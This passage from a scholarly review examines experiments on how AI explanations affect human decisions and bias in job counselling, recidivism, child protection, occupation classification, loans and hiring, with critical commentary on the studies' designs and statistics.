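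The researchers randomly assigned three job centres, with 79 counsellors, to receive explanations with the predictions. At three other centres, 77 counsellors saw only the predictions. Each explanation listed six features chosen by SHAP. For a high-risk rating, these were the six that had raised the person's risk most. The experiment ran from October 2019 to June 2020, and in December 2021 the researchers collected data on who had stayed unemployed.

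This design has two large advantages over the judges' study. The counsellors assessed real people whose outcomes the researchers later learned, and the comparison group saw the same kind of prediction without an explanation.

### From a conflicting belief to a worse decision

Wan and colleagues propose that explanations can harm decisions in the following way:

1. A counsellor who sees the model's predictions forms a simple idea of how it treats a feature, such as that a college education raises the risk of long-term unemployment.
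2. The counsellor already believes the opposite, that a college education helps people find work.
3. The explanation lists college education as a reason for a high-risk rating, which makes the disagreement hard to miss.
4. The counsellor concentrates on college education and neglects other relevant features, such as how long the person has been out of work. The disputed feature then gets too much weight.
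5. The final assessment becomes less accurate, partly because dealing with the disagreement also takes mental effort.

The researchers looked for features that might cause such a conflict by analysing data from the centres where counsellors saw no explanations. One regression related the model's predictions to people's features, and another related the same features to whether counsellors lowered, kept or raised the rating. Both used LASSO, a method that drops features with little influence.

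College education was the feature on which the model and the counsellors clearly differed. The model tended to give graduates a higher risk, while counsellors tended to lower graduates' ratings. The coefficients imply that, with other features equal, the odds of a counsellor lowering a rating rather than raising it were about 2.3 times as high for graduates as for non-graduates.

The main analysis covered 5,728 people whom the model had rated as high-risk, and measured whether the counsellor's final assessment proved correct. Explanations lowered the chance of a correct assessment by 3.5 percentage points when college education was not among the six features, and by 13.9 points when it was. Wan and colleagues attribute the 10.4-point difference to the conflict.

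A second analysis separated cases in which counsellors kept the model's prediction from cases in which they changed it, and a third did the same for counsellors' confidence on a scale from 1 to 5. Adding up the coefficients gives these effects of showing an explanation:

| Effect of the explanation | Prediction kept | Prediction changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being correct, college education not listed | −2.4 points | +2.3 points |
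| Chance of being correct, college education listed | −7.3 points | −19.2 points |
| Confidence, college education not listed | −0.01 | +0.10 |
| Confidence, college education listed | +0.17 | −0.06 |

Most of the harm occurred when the explanation listed college education and counsellors overruled the model. Counsellors who saw college education listed and kept the model's prediction were more confident than those who saw no explanation, but no more accurate.

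These separate figures are less reliable than the overall effect of 10.4 points. An explanation can influence which predictions counsellors overrule, so the overruled cases at the two sets of centres may differ in other ways.

The small number of job centres is a greater weakness. There are only 20 ways to choose three centres out of six, so a two-sided test based on the random assignment cannot produce a p-value below 0.10. The reported p-value for the 10.4 points is below 0.001, but it comes from a regression on individual assessments, and Wan and colleagues describe no adjustment for the assignment of whole centres.

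Comparing cases where the list included college education with cases where it didn't removes any general difference in accuracy between the centres, but not a difference that affected only graduates, such as a local slump in graduate hiring. The experiment also continued into the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have hit some local job markets harder than others.

### Attention was inferred from accuracy

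Wan and colleagues did not measure what counsellors looked at or considered. They inferred a shift in attention from the fall in accuracy, which could have other causes. For example, a counsellor who saw college education listed as a risk might have decided the model was wrong and overruled it, without neglecting any other feature.

Researchers could help distinguish these possibilities by estimating, from counsellors' decisions, how much weight they give each feature. If the proposed mechanism is right, counsellors should give less weight to features such as the length of unemployment when college education is on the list. Researchers could also track counsellors' gaze, as Woodhams and colleagues did with crime analysts. They would also need to measure each counsellor's beliefs, because the belief about college education in this experiment is an average across the centres without explanations.

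### Nationality and age at the job centres

Liu and colleagues warned about explanations that strengthen a user's existing bias, but Wan and colleagues studied an explanation that contradicted counsellors' beliefs about a feature that is not a protected attribute.

Their result still matters for prejudice because it suggests that contradicting a false belief may not correct it. Suppose a counsellor wrongly believes that foreigners take longer to find work, and an explanation lists foreign nationality as a reason for a low-risk rating. The counsellor might focus on nationality, reject the prediction and raise the rating, making a worse decision because of an explanation meant to counter the prejudice.

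In the regressions for the centres without explanations, the odds of a counsellor raising a rating instead of lowering it were about 4% higher for people from outside the European Economic Area. This difference was much smaller than the one for graduates. Age hardly affected counsellors' changes, but the model gave older people a higher risk, especially those over 56, so some explanations probably listed age. Wan and colleagues did not report whether counsellors who saw explanations gave more weight to age or nationality, but they could find out by running the same regression for the other three centres.

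Age could cause the same kind of conflict in court that college education caused at the job centres. A judge may see youth as a reason for leniency, while in a risk tool it raises the predicted chance of another arrest. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in a sentencing study by Stevenson and Doleac, age, race, employment and marital status all predicted when judges departed from a tool's advice. Being Black was associated with longer sentences, and the other characteristics with more lenient ones. If an explanation listed youth as a risk factor, some judges might overrule the tool in the young defendant's favour.

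### Professionals who saw scores without explanations

Other studies give professionals scores without explanations, and either compare them with crowdworkers or observe them at work. These studies show what professionals pay attention to and how readily they follow a model, but they cannot measure the effect of explaining a score.

*A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) compared 541 crowdworkers with 68 people with relevant expertise, including data scientists, criminology students and professionals from Catalonia's justice department. Participants predicted violent reoffending in 11 cases based on 23 risk items, and most could revise each prediction after seeing a model's score.

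When participants chose the three most important items, those with expertise in criminal justice more often picked things that can change, such as a poor response to psychological treatment, while crowdworkers and data scientists more often picked fixed facts, such as a history of violence. Age, sex and race are also fixed, so professionals might be less inclined to name them than the crowdworkers in the 2021 experiment were. Portela and colleagues' survey is a poor test of this, because the model took age, gender and nationality as general inputs, separate from the 23 items.

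People with expertise in criminal justice revised 37% of their predictions after seeing the model's score, compared with 26% for crowdworkers and 13% for data scientists.

In focus groups, professionals who use the Catalan tool also said that they sometimes offset a high value on one item with a lower value on another so that the score matches their own view of the person. An explanation of such a score would be misleading, because the reasons it listed would partly reflect those adjustments.

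*Triage Score* (2026) reports a recent field trial in Utah courts in which judges either did or did not receive the Public Safety Assessment when they made the first decision about release after an arrest. The trial varied access to the score, not to an explanation of it. The researchers also obtained the materials judges had seen, including the arresting officer's account of the alleged offence. A similar trial with explained scores could use such records to estimate how explanations change the weight judges give to age, the charge and the officer's account.

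The trial with the most evidence about professionals' attention was in child protection. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly varied whether teams of social workers in a Colorado county could see a risk score when they decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The trial covered 4,681 children. The score, from 1 to 20, estimated the chance that a child would enter foster care within two years. The model did not use race. Workers knew what kinds of information it used, but they were not told why a particular score was high or low.

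Without the score, Black children with below-median risk were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children at similar risk. With the score, both groups were investigated at about the same rate. The sample included only 170 Black children, so the size of this change is very uncertain. Still, these real decisions are evidence that a score without an explanation can reduce a racial disparity.

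The teams' notes suggest that the score also led them to discuss family structure and recent changes in a family's circumstances more, which complemented the past records behind the score. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from having to piece together a family's history and left them freer to consider the current allegation. If the teams had also seen a list of the features behind each score, they might have spent more of their limited time on history the model had already used.

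## Explanations that show or hide a model's bias in occupation, loan and hiring decisions

The experiments on static explanations of defendants' risk scores used models that did not use race, so no explanation could list race as a reason for a score. To find out how people react when an explanation reveals a protected attribute, we have to look at other kinds of decisions.

One experiment explained the same predictions about people's occupations using either gendered words or words about the job. A second used loan models that discriminated either through gender itself or through a proxy, the applicant's university. A third used a hiring assistant that favoured one gender but mentioned only qualifications in its explanations.

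People were much more likely to consider the model unfair when an explanation showed gender, but their decisions did not reliably become fairer. Where disparities did shrink, people were no better at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

### Professors, teachers and gendered words

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) asked 600 laypeople to judge whether short online biographies described professors or teachers. Recruiters face a similar problem when they search the web for candidates. In the study's data, 55% of the professors were men and 60% of the teachers were women. Models trained on such data tend to mistake women professors for teachers and men teachers for professors.

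The researchers trained two logistic regression models that had no words in common. One used 543 words typical of professors or teachers, such as "faculty", "kindergarten" and "phd". The other used the 214 words that best predicted a person's gender. These included pronouns, "husband" and "wife", but also words like "dance", "art" and "engineering".

The researchers chose 14 biographies on which both models made the same prediction with similar confidence, and randomly assigned participants to three equal groups. One group saw only the predictions. The other two also saw highlighted words, which were job-related for one group and gendered for the other. Blue marked words that pointed to professor and orange marked words that pointed to teacher, with stronger colours for more important words. Because everyone saw the same predictions, any difference between the groups must come from the explanations.

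One biography described a female professor. In the job-related version, "research" was blue and "students" was orange, and the model correctly predicted professor because it put the probability above 50%. Suppose, with invented weights, that "research" adds 1.0 to the log-odds of professor and "students" subtracts 0.6, for a total of 0.4, or a probability of 60%. If the biography also mentions "engineering", the gendered model could reach the same 60% by adding 0.9 for that word and subtracting 0.5 for "she". Participants shown either version would see the same biography and prediction, but only those shown the gendered version would see that "she" lowered the probability of professor.

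Six of the 14 predictions were wrong, and all six matched the stereotype. The models classified three women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors. Another six predictions matched the stereotype and were right. In the remaining two, the models correctly classified a woman professor and a man teacher. These two came early in the test so that participants would not conclude that the AI always based its predictions on gender.

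| | No explanation | Job-related words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Predictions overridden | 40.4% | 39.0% | 43.5% |
| Wrong predictions overridden, as a share of all decisions | 25.0% | 23.0% | 25.7% |
| Right predictions overridden, as a share of all decisions | 15.5% | 16.0% | 17.8% |
| Gender gap in teachers mistaken for professors | 19.0 points | 19.9 points | 16.2 points |
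| Gender gap in professors mistaken for teachers | 19.3 points | 24.1 points | 9.7 points |

Participants who saw gendered words overrode significantly more predictions than those who saw job-related words. The gender gaps in error rates were smaller with gendered words than with no explanation, and slightly larger with job-related words. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, even though participants earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

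After the task, the two groups that saw explanations rated the AI's fairness from 1 to 5. The average was 2.54 in the group shown gendered words and 3.53 in the group shown job-related words. People who gave the lowest ratings had overridden 52% of the predictions, and people who gave the highest had overridden 31%. Schoeffer and colleagues think that seeing gendered words made people distrust the AI and therefore override it. This is plausible, but the ratings came last, so some participants may have called the AI unfair because they had already disagreed with it so often.

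### Smaller gaps without better judgement

The gendered words did not help people find the AI's mistakes. The share of decisions in which participants overrode a wrong prediction was 0.7 percentage points higher among those who saw gendered words than among those who saw no explanation. The share in which they overrode a right prediction was 2.3 points higher, and only this increase was significant.

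The gender gaps shrank anyway because of how the researchers chose the biographies. The percentages in the table fit the 12 biographies with stereotyped predictions, without the two exceptions. In those 12, the AI took every woman for a teacher and every man for a professor, so any override went against the stereotype, whether or not it was correct. If *o* is the share of predictions that participants overrode, the average of the two gender gaps is

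average gap = 1 − 2*o*.

With gendered words, *o* was 0.435, which gives an average gap of 13 percentage points. With no explanation, it was 0.404, which gives 19 points, and with job-related words, it was 0.390, which gives 22 points. These gaps match those in the table. Someone who decided by tossing a coin would override half the predictions and have no gender gap on average, but would be right only half the time.

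The smaller gaps are real, and a woman professor whom the AI took for a teacher had a better chance of being classified correctly. But in this design the gaps reveal almost nothing beyond how often people disagreed with the AI. De-Arteaga seems similarly cautious, saying in Gallaga's summary in *When Should Humans Override AI?* that the explanations do not "lead humans to make better quality decisions or fairer decisions".

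The evidence that job-related words reinforced stereotypes is also mixed. The next table shows how often participants classified each kind of person as a professor.

| Classified as a professor | No explanation | Job-related words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who were professors | 78.1% | 83.0% | 73.1% |
| Men who were teachers | 58.9% | 67.0% | 60.4% |
| Women who were professors | 58.7% | 58.9% | 63.4% |
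| Women who were teachers | 39.9% | 47.1% | 44.2% |

When the explanation highlighted job-related words, participants accepted the AI's wrong prediction that a man was a professor significantly more often than people who saw no explanation (67.0% versus 58.9%), which fits the stereotype. But they also mistook women teachers for professors significantly more often, which goes against the stereotype. They corrected the AI's mistakes about women professors as often as people who saw no explanation. Highlighting words such as "faculty" may simply have made many people look more like professors, with a somewhat larger effect for men.

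The test was also harder than ordinary use of such a model, because the researchers left out biographies on which either model was more than 80% confident and then removed those that seemed too easy for people. If the AI were more accurate, people who overrode more predictions because they saw gendered words would make more mistakes.

### Loans and a proxy for gender

The gendered explanations contained only gendered words, which made the bias unusually easy to see. In practice, a protected attribute would more often appear among other features, or a proxy would appear in its place. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) tested both situations with 350 people in the United States who predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time.

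The applicants came from Prosper, a website for small loans. Participants saw the size and purpose of each loan and the applicant's occupation, employment status and state. American lenders are not allowed to use gender in these decisions, so it was missing from the data. The researchers assigned the applicants genders artificially, so that 60% of men and 40% of women had repaid on time.

One model used this gender feature directly. In the other version, the researchers withheld gender from both the model and the participants but gave them each applicant's university, which was also made up. Some applicants had attended women's colleges, so the model could discriminate against women by giving those colleges a negative weight.

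Participants judged two sets of 10 applicants, each with five men and five women. In each set, the model predicted that three men and two women would repay. The researchers measured gender parity by dividing the acceptance rate for women by the rate for men:

parity = (2/5) / (3/5) = 0.67.

A ratio of 1 means equal acceptance rates, and American anti-discrimination rules treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. A participant who accepted one more woman than the model did, but otherwise followed it, would have a ratio of 1.

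Some participants saw only the predictions. Others also saw bars showing how much each feature had pushed the model towards "complete" or "late". After the first 10 applicants, the researchers told everyone that the model had failed the 80% test. In the university version, about half the participants also saw a chart of how strongly each university was associated with women or men. The rest read only a general warning that models can discriminate through proxies, such as postcode for race.

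The table shows the estimated effects on the five-point fairness rating, on parity and on the share of women accepted. An asterisk marks effects that were significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Change | Fairness rating | Parity | Women accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model uses gender** | | | |
| Explanation added | −0.89* | −0.13* | −13 points* |
| Bias disclosed, no explanation | −0.29 | +0.09 | +6 points |
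| Bias disclosed, with explanation | −0.01 | +0.09 | +8 points* |
| **Model uses university** | | | |
| Explanation added | +0.11 | −0.10* | −7 points* |
| Bias disclosed, no explanation | −0.21 | +0.04 | +3 points |
| Bias and correlation disclosed, no explanation | −0.42* | +0.06 | +8 points |
| Bias disclosed, with explanation | −0.43* | +0.10* | +7 points* |
| Bias and correlation disclosed, with explanation | −0.66* | +0.16* | +10 points* |

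When the model used gender, the explanation made people rate it as much less fair. The share who cited unfairness between genders as a reason for disagreeing with the model also rose by 33 percentage points. Yet people who saw the explanation accepted women at a rate 13 percentage points lower than those who saw none. This is equivalent to about two in three people accepting one fewer woman out of five. Acceptance of men did not change significantly.

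When the model based its predictions on university, people who saw the explanation accepted fewer women but did not rate the model as less fair. As the occupation experiment would suggest, this harmless-looking explanation did not prevent biased decisions, but neither did the one that showed gender openly.

### How participants explained their loan decisions

Participants' written reasons help explain why they could see a bias and still follow it. Without explanations, people rarely mentioned gender before the researchers disclosed the bias, but when given explanations, they often wrote that they had tried to ignore it.

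Participants who ignore gender may still agree with a biased prediction because the other features look bad. One participant agreed that a woman would pay late and wrote, "The large amount of negatives aside from gender still point towards being late." This could be a fair judgement, but seeing a long row of negative bars might also have led the participant to judge her loan or her job more harshly. Others used the bias openly, including one who accepted a man "because according to AI, male gender is more likely to complete loan".

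In the university version, participants who saw no explanations relied on their own impressions of the universities, and one had "never heard of Kenyon College". Participants who saw that the model gave a women's college a negative weight sometimes mistook this proxy for gender for a sign of low quality. One wrote that an applicant "didn't go to a good college". The researchers had chosen liberal arts colleges with similar rankings, so the weight had nothing to do with quality. The explanation let these participants justify a decision that disadvantaged women as a judgment about the college.

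The fall in parity is harder to interpret because Goyal and colleagues counted a "neutral" answer as agreement with the model. A participant who distrusted a prediction because of gender, but did not feel able to reverse it, could choose "neutral" and add to the measured bias. Participants who mentioned gender when judging women tended to choose "complete" or "neutral", so at least some of the fall may reflect hesitation rather than acceptance of the bias.

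The accuracy results are also hard to interpret. Explanations improved accuracy by about four percentage points when the model used gender and about two when it used university, but the researchers estimated the correct answers from data in which they had made women less likely to repay. Someone who rated women lower was therefore more accurate by that standard. Scoring predictions against arrest labels can favor biased ones in the same way.

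### Disclosing the bias and the correlation

Among participants who saw no explanations, disclosing the model's bias had little effect. Adding the chart of universities made them rate the model as less fair, but did not significantly change parity. They knew that the model disadvantaged women's colleges, but could not see how much the university mattered for a particular applicant.

When people saw explanations, disclosing the model's bias significantly improved parity in the university version, and the improvement was larger when people also learned which universities had mostly women students. Both the chart and the bars seem useful, because the chart identifies the proxy and the bars show how heavily it counted. One participant who had seen the bias disclosure but not the chart suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college, but did not know how to recognise discrimination from the bars.

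Most of this improvement only offset the harm the explanations had done. In every version, people who saw both an explanation and a disclosure rated the model as less fair than people who saw neither did. But their parity differed by only +0.01 when the model used gender, −0.03 when it used university and they were told of the bias, and +0.03 when they also saw the chart. None of these parity differences was significant. The combination is useful for helping an auditor notice a biased model, but this experiment gives no reason to prefer it to showing the prediction alone if the aim is fairer decisions.

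Everyone received at least the bias disclosure before seeing the second set of applicants, so no group shows how much people would have changed with practice alone. Practice probably does not explain all of the improvement in the explanation groups, since people without explanations had the same practice and changed less.

Disclosing the bias did not persuade everyone. One participant who read about it wrote, "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". People who trusted AI more before the experiment, the users who most need a warning about hidden bias, also rated the university model as fairer.

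### A hiring assistant that hid its preference

The loan experiment measured decisions people made while seeing the model's prediction. A biased model could also change how people decide after they stop using it. *When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025) studied this by asking people to act as hiring managers and choose between two candidates, first 20 times alone, then 20 times with an AI assistant's recommendations, then 20 more times alone.

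Each candidate had a photograph and scores from 2 to 10 for experience, education, references and soft skills. Only the photograph indicated gender. In 14 of the 20 pairs in each stage, a man competed with a woman. For half the participants the assistant always recommended the man in these pairs, and for the others it always recommended the woman. Within each half, some participants saw only the recommendation, and others also saw a counterfactual explanation such as "If candidate B's Education had been higher, I would have recommended candidate B."

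These explanations were false. Suppose a man and a woman both have total scores of 28, but the man has 8 for education and the woman has 6. The version that favours men recommends the man, and its explanation mentions the woman's lower education score. But it would still recommend the man if her education score rose to 10, because it always does. The researchers used this rule instead of a trained model so that they could control the bias exactly. The experiment therefore tests only misleading counterfactuals.

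Kuhl and Bush analysed 294 participants after excluding people who failed quality checks. When the candidates had equal total scores, participants followed the assistant about 70% of the time. Counterfactuals had no significant effect on this share, or on trust or confidence. When asked what they had noticed about the assistant, only eight people commented on any systematic bias. Another 51 tried to work out its method, and some guessed that it gave extra weight to education or favoured the candidate on the left.

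The difference appeared in the last 20 choices, which participants made alone. Kuhl and Bush compared how often people chose the man before and after working with the assistant, using only pairs with equal total scores. People who had seen recommendations without explanations chose the gender the assistant had favoured more often than before. People who had seen counterfactuals chose that gender less often than before.

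Explanations had a statistically significant effect on the direction of this shift (p = 0.003), but the researchers don't report testing whether each group's shift differed from zero. The result is therefore good evidence that the groups with and without explanations shifted differently, but weaker evidence that explanations reversed the shift rather than just preventing people from adopting the bias.

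Each person's shift is also calculated from very few choices. The difference between two candidates' total scores had a standard deviation of about 5 points. If the differences were roughly normally distributed, about 8% of pairs would tie, or about one of the 14 mixed pairs in each stage. Consistent with that estimate, only 130 of the 294 participants had ties both before and after and could be included. Most of them probably contributed just one or two choices from each stage, and each of the four groups had only 31 to 37 people.

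Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations made people resist the assistant, perhaps because they sensed its bias without being able to name it. The explanations may instead have drawn attention to the rejected candidate. In mixed pairs, this candidate was always of the disfavoured gender, and the explanation implied that the candidate had lost over a single score. After reading this repeatedly, people may have become more sympathetic to that gender without suspecting the assistant. The experiment cannot distinguish between these accounts.

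Other research on lasting effects found different results. Bauer and colleagues found that people who had seen a model's explanations kept weighing borrowers' traits as the model did, while people who had seen only its predictions did not. Goyal and colleagues describe an experiment by Wang, Liang and Yin on bidding for rental housing, in which explanations made decisions less fair even after participants stopped seeing the model's output. People could learn the model's weights from the explanations in Bauer and colleagues' study because these showed how it actually weighed each trait, but the hiring explanations never mentioned gender, so people could not learn from them how the model weighed it. This may partly explain why the results differ, but a single experiment with misleading counterfactuals is not enough to expect that hidden bias will generally provoke a reaction.

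### Noticing a bias and acting on it

Visible bias was easier to recognise in both experiments that compared it with hidden bias. The effect on decisions was less consistent.

| Experiment and explanation | Did people see unfairness? | Decisions compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations, gendered words | Yes, more than with job-related words | Smaller gender gaps, no gain in accuracy |
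| Occupations, job-related words | Less than with gendered words | Slightly larger gender gaps |
| Loans, gender | Yes | Fewer women accepted |
| Loans, university | No more than without an explanation | Fewer women accepted |
| Hiring, qualifications only | Almost nobody mentioned bias | No significant change with the AI, but later choices moved against its bias |

Showing an attribute such as gender in an explanation can therefore lead people to correct the model, but it did so in only one of the two experiments that tried it. The difference may come from what else the explanation showed. In the occupation experiment, the gendered explanation gave no legitimate reason for the prediction. In the loan experiment, gender was one bar among several, so a person could reject it and still find reasons to agree with the model. An explanation of a recidivism model that used race would look more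 like the loan display, with race listed beside prior arrests and missed court dates.

The comparisons also differ. The clearest result about overrides in the occupation experiment comes from comparing gendered words with job-related words, while the loan experiment compared explanations with predictions alone. Goyal and colleagues did not test whether the effect on parity differed between the gender and university versions. The estimates of −0.13 and −0.10 are close, so there is little sign that seeing applicants' gender protected women.

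The effects of hidden bias also varied. Explanations passed the bias on most clearly in the university version, where some people accepted the model's implied ranking of colleges. In the hiring experiment, people followed the biased assistant about as often with explanations as without them, and afterwards moved away from its preference. Omitting the protected attribute from an explanation does not ensure fairness, but it does not always lead people to adopt the bias.

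### Attention to demographics and fixation

The loan experiment supports a version of the finding behind Liu and colleagues' warning that interactive explanations make people fixate on demographic features. That finding was about which features people named as important, and in the loan experiment, people who saw explanations mentioned gender more often in their reasons. But greater attention to gender cannot simply mean greater prejudice if people who see gendered words go against a stereotype.

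These findings don't contradict each other, because people who notice gender may either hold it against women or correct for it. The 2021 survey answers likewise don't show which of these people did. In the loan experiment, people paid more attention to gender and often disapproved of its use, but accepted fewer women. In the occupation experiment, people who saw gendered words thought the AI was less fair and went against the stereotype more often.

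However, neither experiment directly tests the 2021 result, because both used static explanations and neither asked participants to choose their three most important features.

### Correcting errors or reversing them

A correction is accurate if people override more wrong predictions without also overriding more right ones. The occupation experiment found no improvement by that standard. Participants who thought the AI was less fair overrode more of its wrong and right predictions, in roughly the same proportion. Some women professors benefited, but participants also mislabeled more men professors as teachers.

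In the loan experiment, people who learned about the bias while seeing explanations accepted more women. Accuracy fell by about one or two percentage points in the university version, and people approved more applicants who would have paid late. The researchers had built a lower repayment rate for women into the data, so this drop is not good evidence that accepting more women was a mistake. The experiment does not show how accurate people's decisions would have been if women and men had repaid equally often.

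The hiring experiment compared candidates with equal total scores, so choosing either one could be reasonable, and bias appears only as a pattern across many choices. If people who had favoured neither gender began to prefer the gender the assistant had rejected, they would have acquired the opposite bias. If they had started with the same bias as the assistant, that shift could have made them more even-handed. Kuhl and Bush raise the concern that one bias may have replaced another, but the average change in choices cannot show whether this happened without each group's initial preferences.

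Suppose a recidivism model flags 12 defendants from one group as high-risk. Eight of them are later arrested again and four are not. Another six people in the group are not flagged and have no new arrest, so the false positive rate is 4/10, or 40%. A judge who suspects the model of racial bias then overrides three of the 12 flags at random. On average, two of these three defendants will have a new arrest and one will not. The false positive rate falls to 3/10, which narrows the disparity with any group whose rate is lower still, but the remaining flags are only as reliable as before, because two-thirds of the flagged defendants still have a new arrest.

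Some people would still welcome that change because a general discount might offset bias in the arrest data. But the judge would be correcting for the group without identifying which defendants the model had misjudged. The lower scores that participants gave Black defendants in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment could have the same limitation.

Schoeffer and colleagues suggest telling people directly about a model's fairness instead of expecting them to infer it from highlighted features. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tests a visual display of a model's fairness for parole decisions. Decision-makers can use information about groups to see which way a model tends to err. To know which predictions to correct, they also need information that distinguishes one defendant from another, such as evidence that a man missed his court date because he was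 in hospital.

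## Whether explanations make biased judgements look legitimate

The experiments on occupations, loans and hiring measured what people noticed about a biased model and what they decided. But an explanation could do harm without changing a single decision, by making a biased one seem better justified than it is. The argument that explanations legitimate bias in this way has three premises:

1. Explanations make people more willing to accept a prediction, whether or not it is right.
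2. People who choose on unacceptable grounds, such as race, give acceptable reasons for the choice.
3. Readers cannot tell from an explanation whether the model behind it is fair.

If all three are true, a judge who wants to detain a man partly because he is Black can cite the explanation in the detention order, and a reviewing court will see no sign that race influenced either the model or the judge.

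Liu and colleagues warned that interactive explanations might reinforce bias, and compared this danger to ethical concerns that earlier researchers had raised about static explanations. The studies they cite mainly measured accuracy, racial disparity and acceptance of predictions, not how justified a decision seemed. The evidence that explanations make biased judgements look legitimate therefore has to come from research designed for other purposes.

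### Acceptance of right and wrong predictions

Lai and Tan, two of the three researchers behind the 2021 experiment, had earlier tested whether an explanation needs any content to be persuasive. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), they asked crowdworkers to tell genuine hotel reviews from invented ones. People without help were right 51.1% of the time, about the same as guessing, while the model was right 87% of the time. Accuracy was 61.9% among people who saw the model's predictions and 72.5% among those who also saw its ten most heavily weighted words highlighted in each review.

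Another group saw the predictions with the same number of words highlighted at random. These people followed the model 73.4% of the time, compared with 78.7% for people who saw the real highlights. Both groups followed it significantly more often than people who saw only the predictions. Random highlights contain no information about the model, so part of the increase came from seeing something that looked like an explanation.

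The gain in accuracy with real highlights does not show that people understood them. Let *a* be the share of right predictions that people followed and *b* the share of wrong ones. The model was right on 87% of the reviews, so the two published figures give

0.87*a* + 0.13*b* = 0.787 (how often people followed the model)

0.87*a* + 0.13(1 − *b*) = 0.725 (how often people were right).

Solving these gives *a* ≈ 0.79 and *b* ≈ 0.74. People followed wrong predictions almost as often as right ones, and Lai and Tan found no significant difference between the two rates for this group. Accuracy rose because people followed the model more often and the model was usually right.

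*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* removed that advantage by using models about as accurate as the people they assisted. Its 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test. Everyone with AI help saw the prediction and the model's confidence in it, and some also saw an explanation. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the predicted answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects nearly cancelled out, and average accuracy on beer reviews was 88% with this explanation and 89% without it.

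Book reviews were an exception. When the model was wrong about a book review, people who saw the explanation were about 5% more accurate than people who saw only the model's confidence. Most people could spot these mistakes without help, and everyone learned after each answer whether it was correct. Participants may therefore have discovered early that the model made obvious errors, and relied on it less.

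A judge has neither advantage. It is rarely obvious whether a defendant will return to court, and the outcome is known only months later, or never if the defendant is detained. In this respect, recidivism prediction resembles the tasks in which explanations made mistakes more persuasive.

Experiments from 2025 on decisions about people only partly support the premise that explanations increase acceptance of AI advice. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, users relied too heavily on a conversational loan assistant, but Kuhl and Bush's counterfactual explanations did not make people follow a biased hiring assistant more often. The effect seems to depend on the form of the explanation and on how easily people can check the AI's answer.

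However, an explanation can make a judgement look legitimate without persuading the judge. If a judge already agrees with a risk score, an explanation can still make them surer of the decision. There are hints of this among professionals. In Wan and colleagues' study, explanations made some employment counsellors more confident but no more accurate, and one judge whom Yacoby and colleagues interviewed expected to feel surer after reading a counterfactual explanation.

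*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* tested a display that may reduce unearned confidence. When the model was unsure, the display gave reasons for both the predicted answer and the second most likely one. People agreed with the model less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve. A risk tool could similarly give equal prominence to the reasons to expect that a defendant will comply and the reasons to expect a violation.

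### Acceptable reasons for choices made on other grounds

Casuistry is specious reasoning used to justify questionable behaviour. *Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reports six studies of it in hiring and college admissions decisions that involved either gender or race. Participants inflated the value of whatever qualifications their preferred candidate had. This let them choose by gender or race while appearing unbiased to others and to themselves.

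Such reasoning is hard to catch. In an invented example, a manager chooses between a man with more experience and a woman with more education, and picks the man because "experience matters most in this job". If the woman had more experience and the man more education, the manager would have picked the man because "education matters most". Each reason is respectable, and the manager may sincerely believe it. Only comparing the two cases reveals that the manager chose whichever criterion favoured the man.

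Sommers and Norton (2007), in *Race-Based Judgments, Race-Neutral Justifications*, studied the same behaviour in jury selection. American lawyers can use peremptory challenges to remove some prospective jurors without giving a reason, but since *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986) they may not do so because of a juror's race. Participants played a prosecutor with one challenge left in a robbery and assault case that relied heavily on DNA evidence, and chose which of two prospective jurors to remove. The experiment illustrated how easily people find race-neutral justifications for choices that race has influenced.

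The legal test for peremptory challenges does little to stop lawyers from striking jurors out of bias. According to *Negotiating Peremptory Challenges*, the neutral reason a lawyer offers does not have to be "persuasive, or even plausible". A judge can still disbelieve the lawyer, but a single stated reason gives the judge little basis for doing so.

Neither of these studies involved AI. They support the premise that people justify biased choices with acceptable reasons, but they also pose a problem for the legitimation argument. If people find such reasons so easily by themselves, a model's list of features may give them few new ones. The list can still make a reason appear to come from an independent source. A judge who says "the assessment identified his missed court date as a risk factor" instead of "he missed a court date" suggests that a source without the judge's prejudices supports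 the same conclusion.

An explanation could even make casuistry harder. Suppose a court's tool always displays the same table of weights, in which a missed court date counts twice as much as a prior conviction. If a judge calls a missed date decisive for one defendant and trivial for the next, a lawyer can point out that the judge has departed from a published standard. Lists generated separately for each defendant offer less protection because the top features change from case to case. Krishna and colleagues found that these features can also change with the explanation method.

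The loan experiment by Goyal and colleagues comes closest to showing casuistry with an AI explanation, because some participants mistook the model's bias against women's colleges for a judgement of quality. But they may have learned this mistaken reason from the model and sincerely based their decisions on it, whereas in casuistry people find a reason to justify a preference they already have.

Researchers could tell these apart with pairs of invented defendants. One has a missed court date and few arrests, and the other has many arrests and perfect court attendance. Half the participants would see the first defendant as Black and the second as white, and the other half would see the reverse. Each participant would choose which defendant to detain and give their main reason. If the reasons people give shift from attendance to arrests when the race labels switch, people are fitting the reason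 to the defendant. Running the experiment with and without a model's feature list would show whether the list makes such shifts more common, or makes other people more likely to accept the reasons.

### Explanations that look the same for fair and biased models

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether people with legal training could recognise a biased bail model from an explanation of it. They recruited 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions. The students saw 37 facts that a model might use, and most often wanted to exclude race and gender and to include earlier jail terms and missed court dates.

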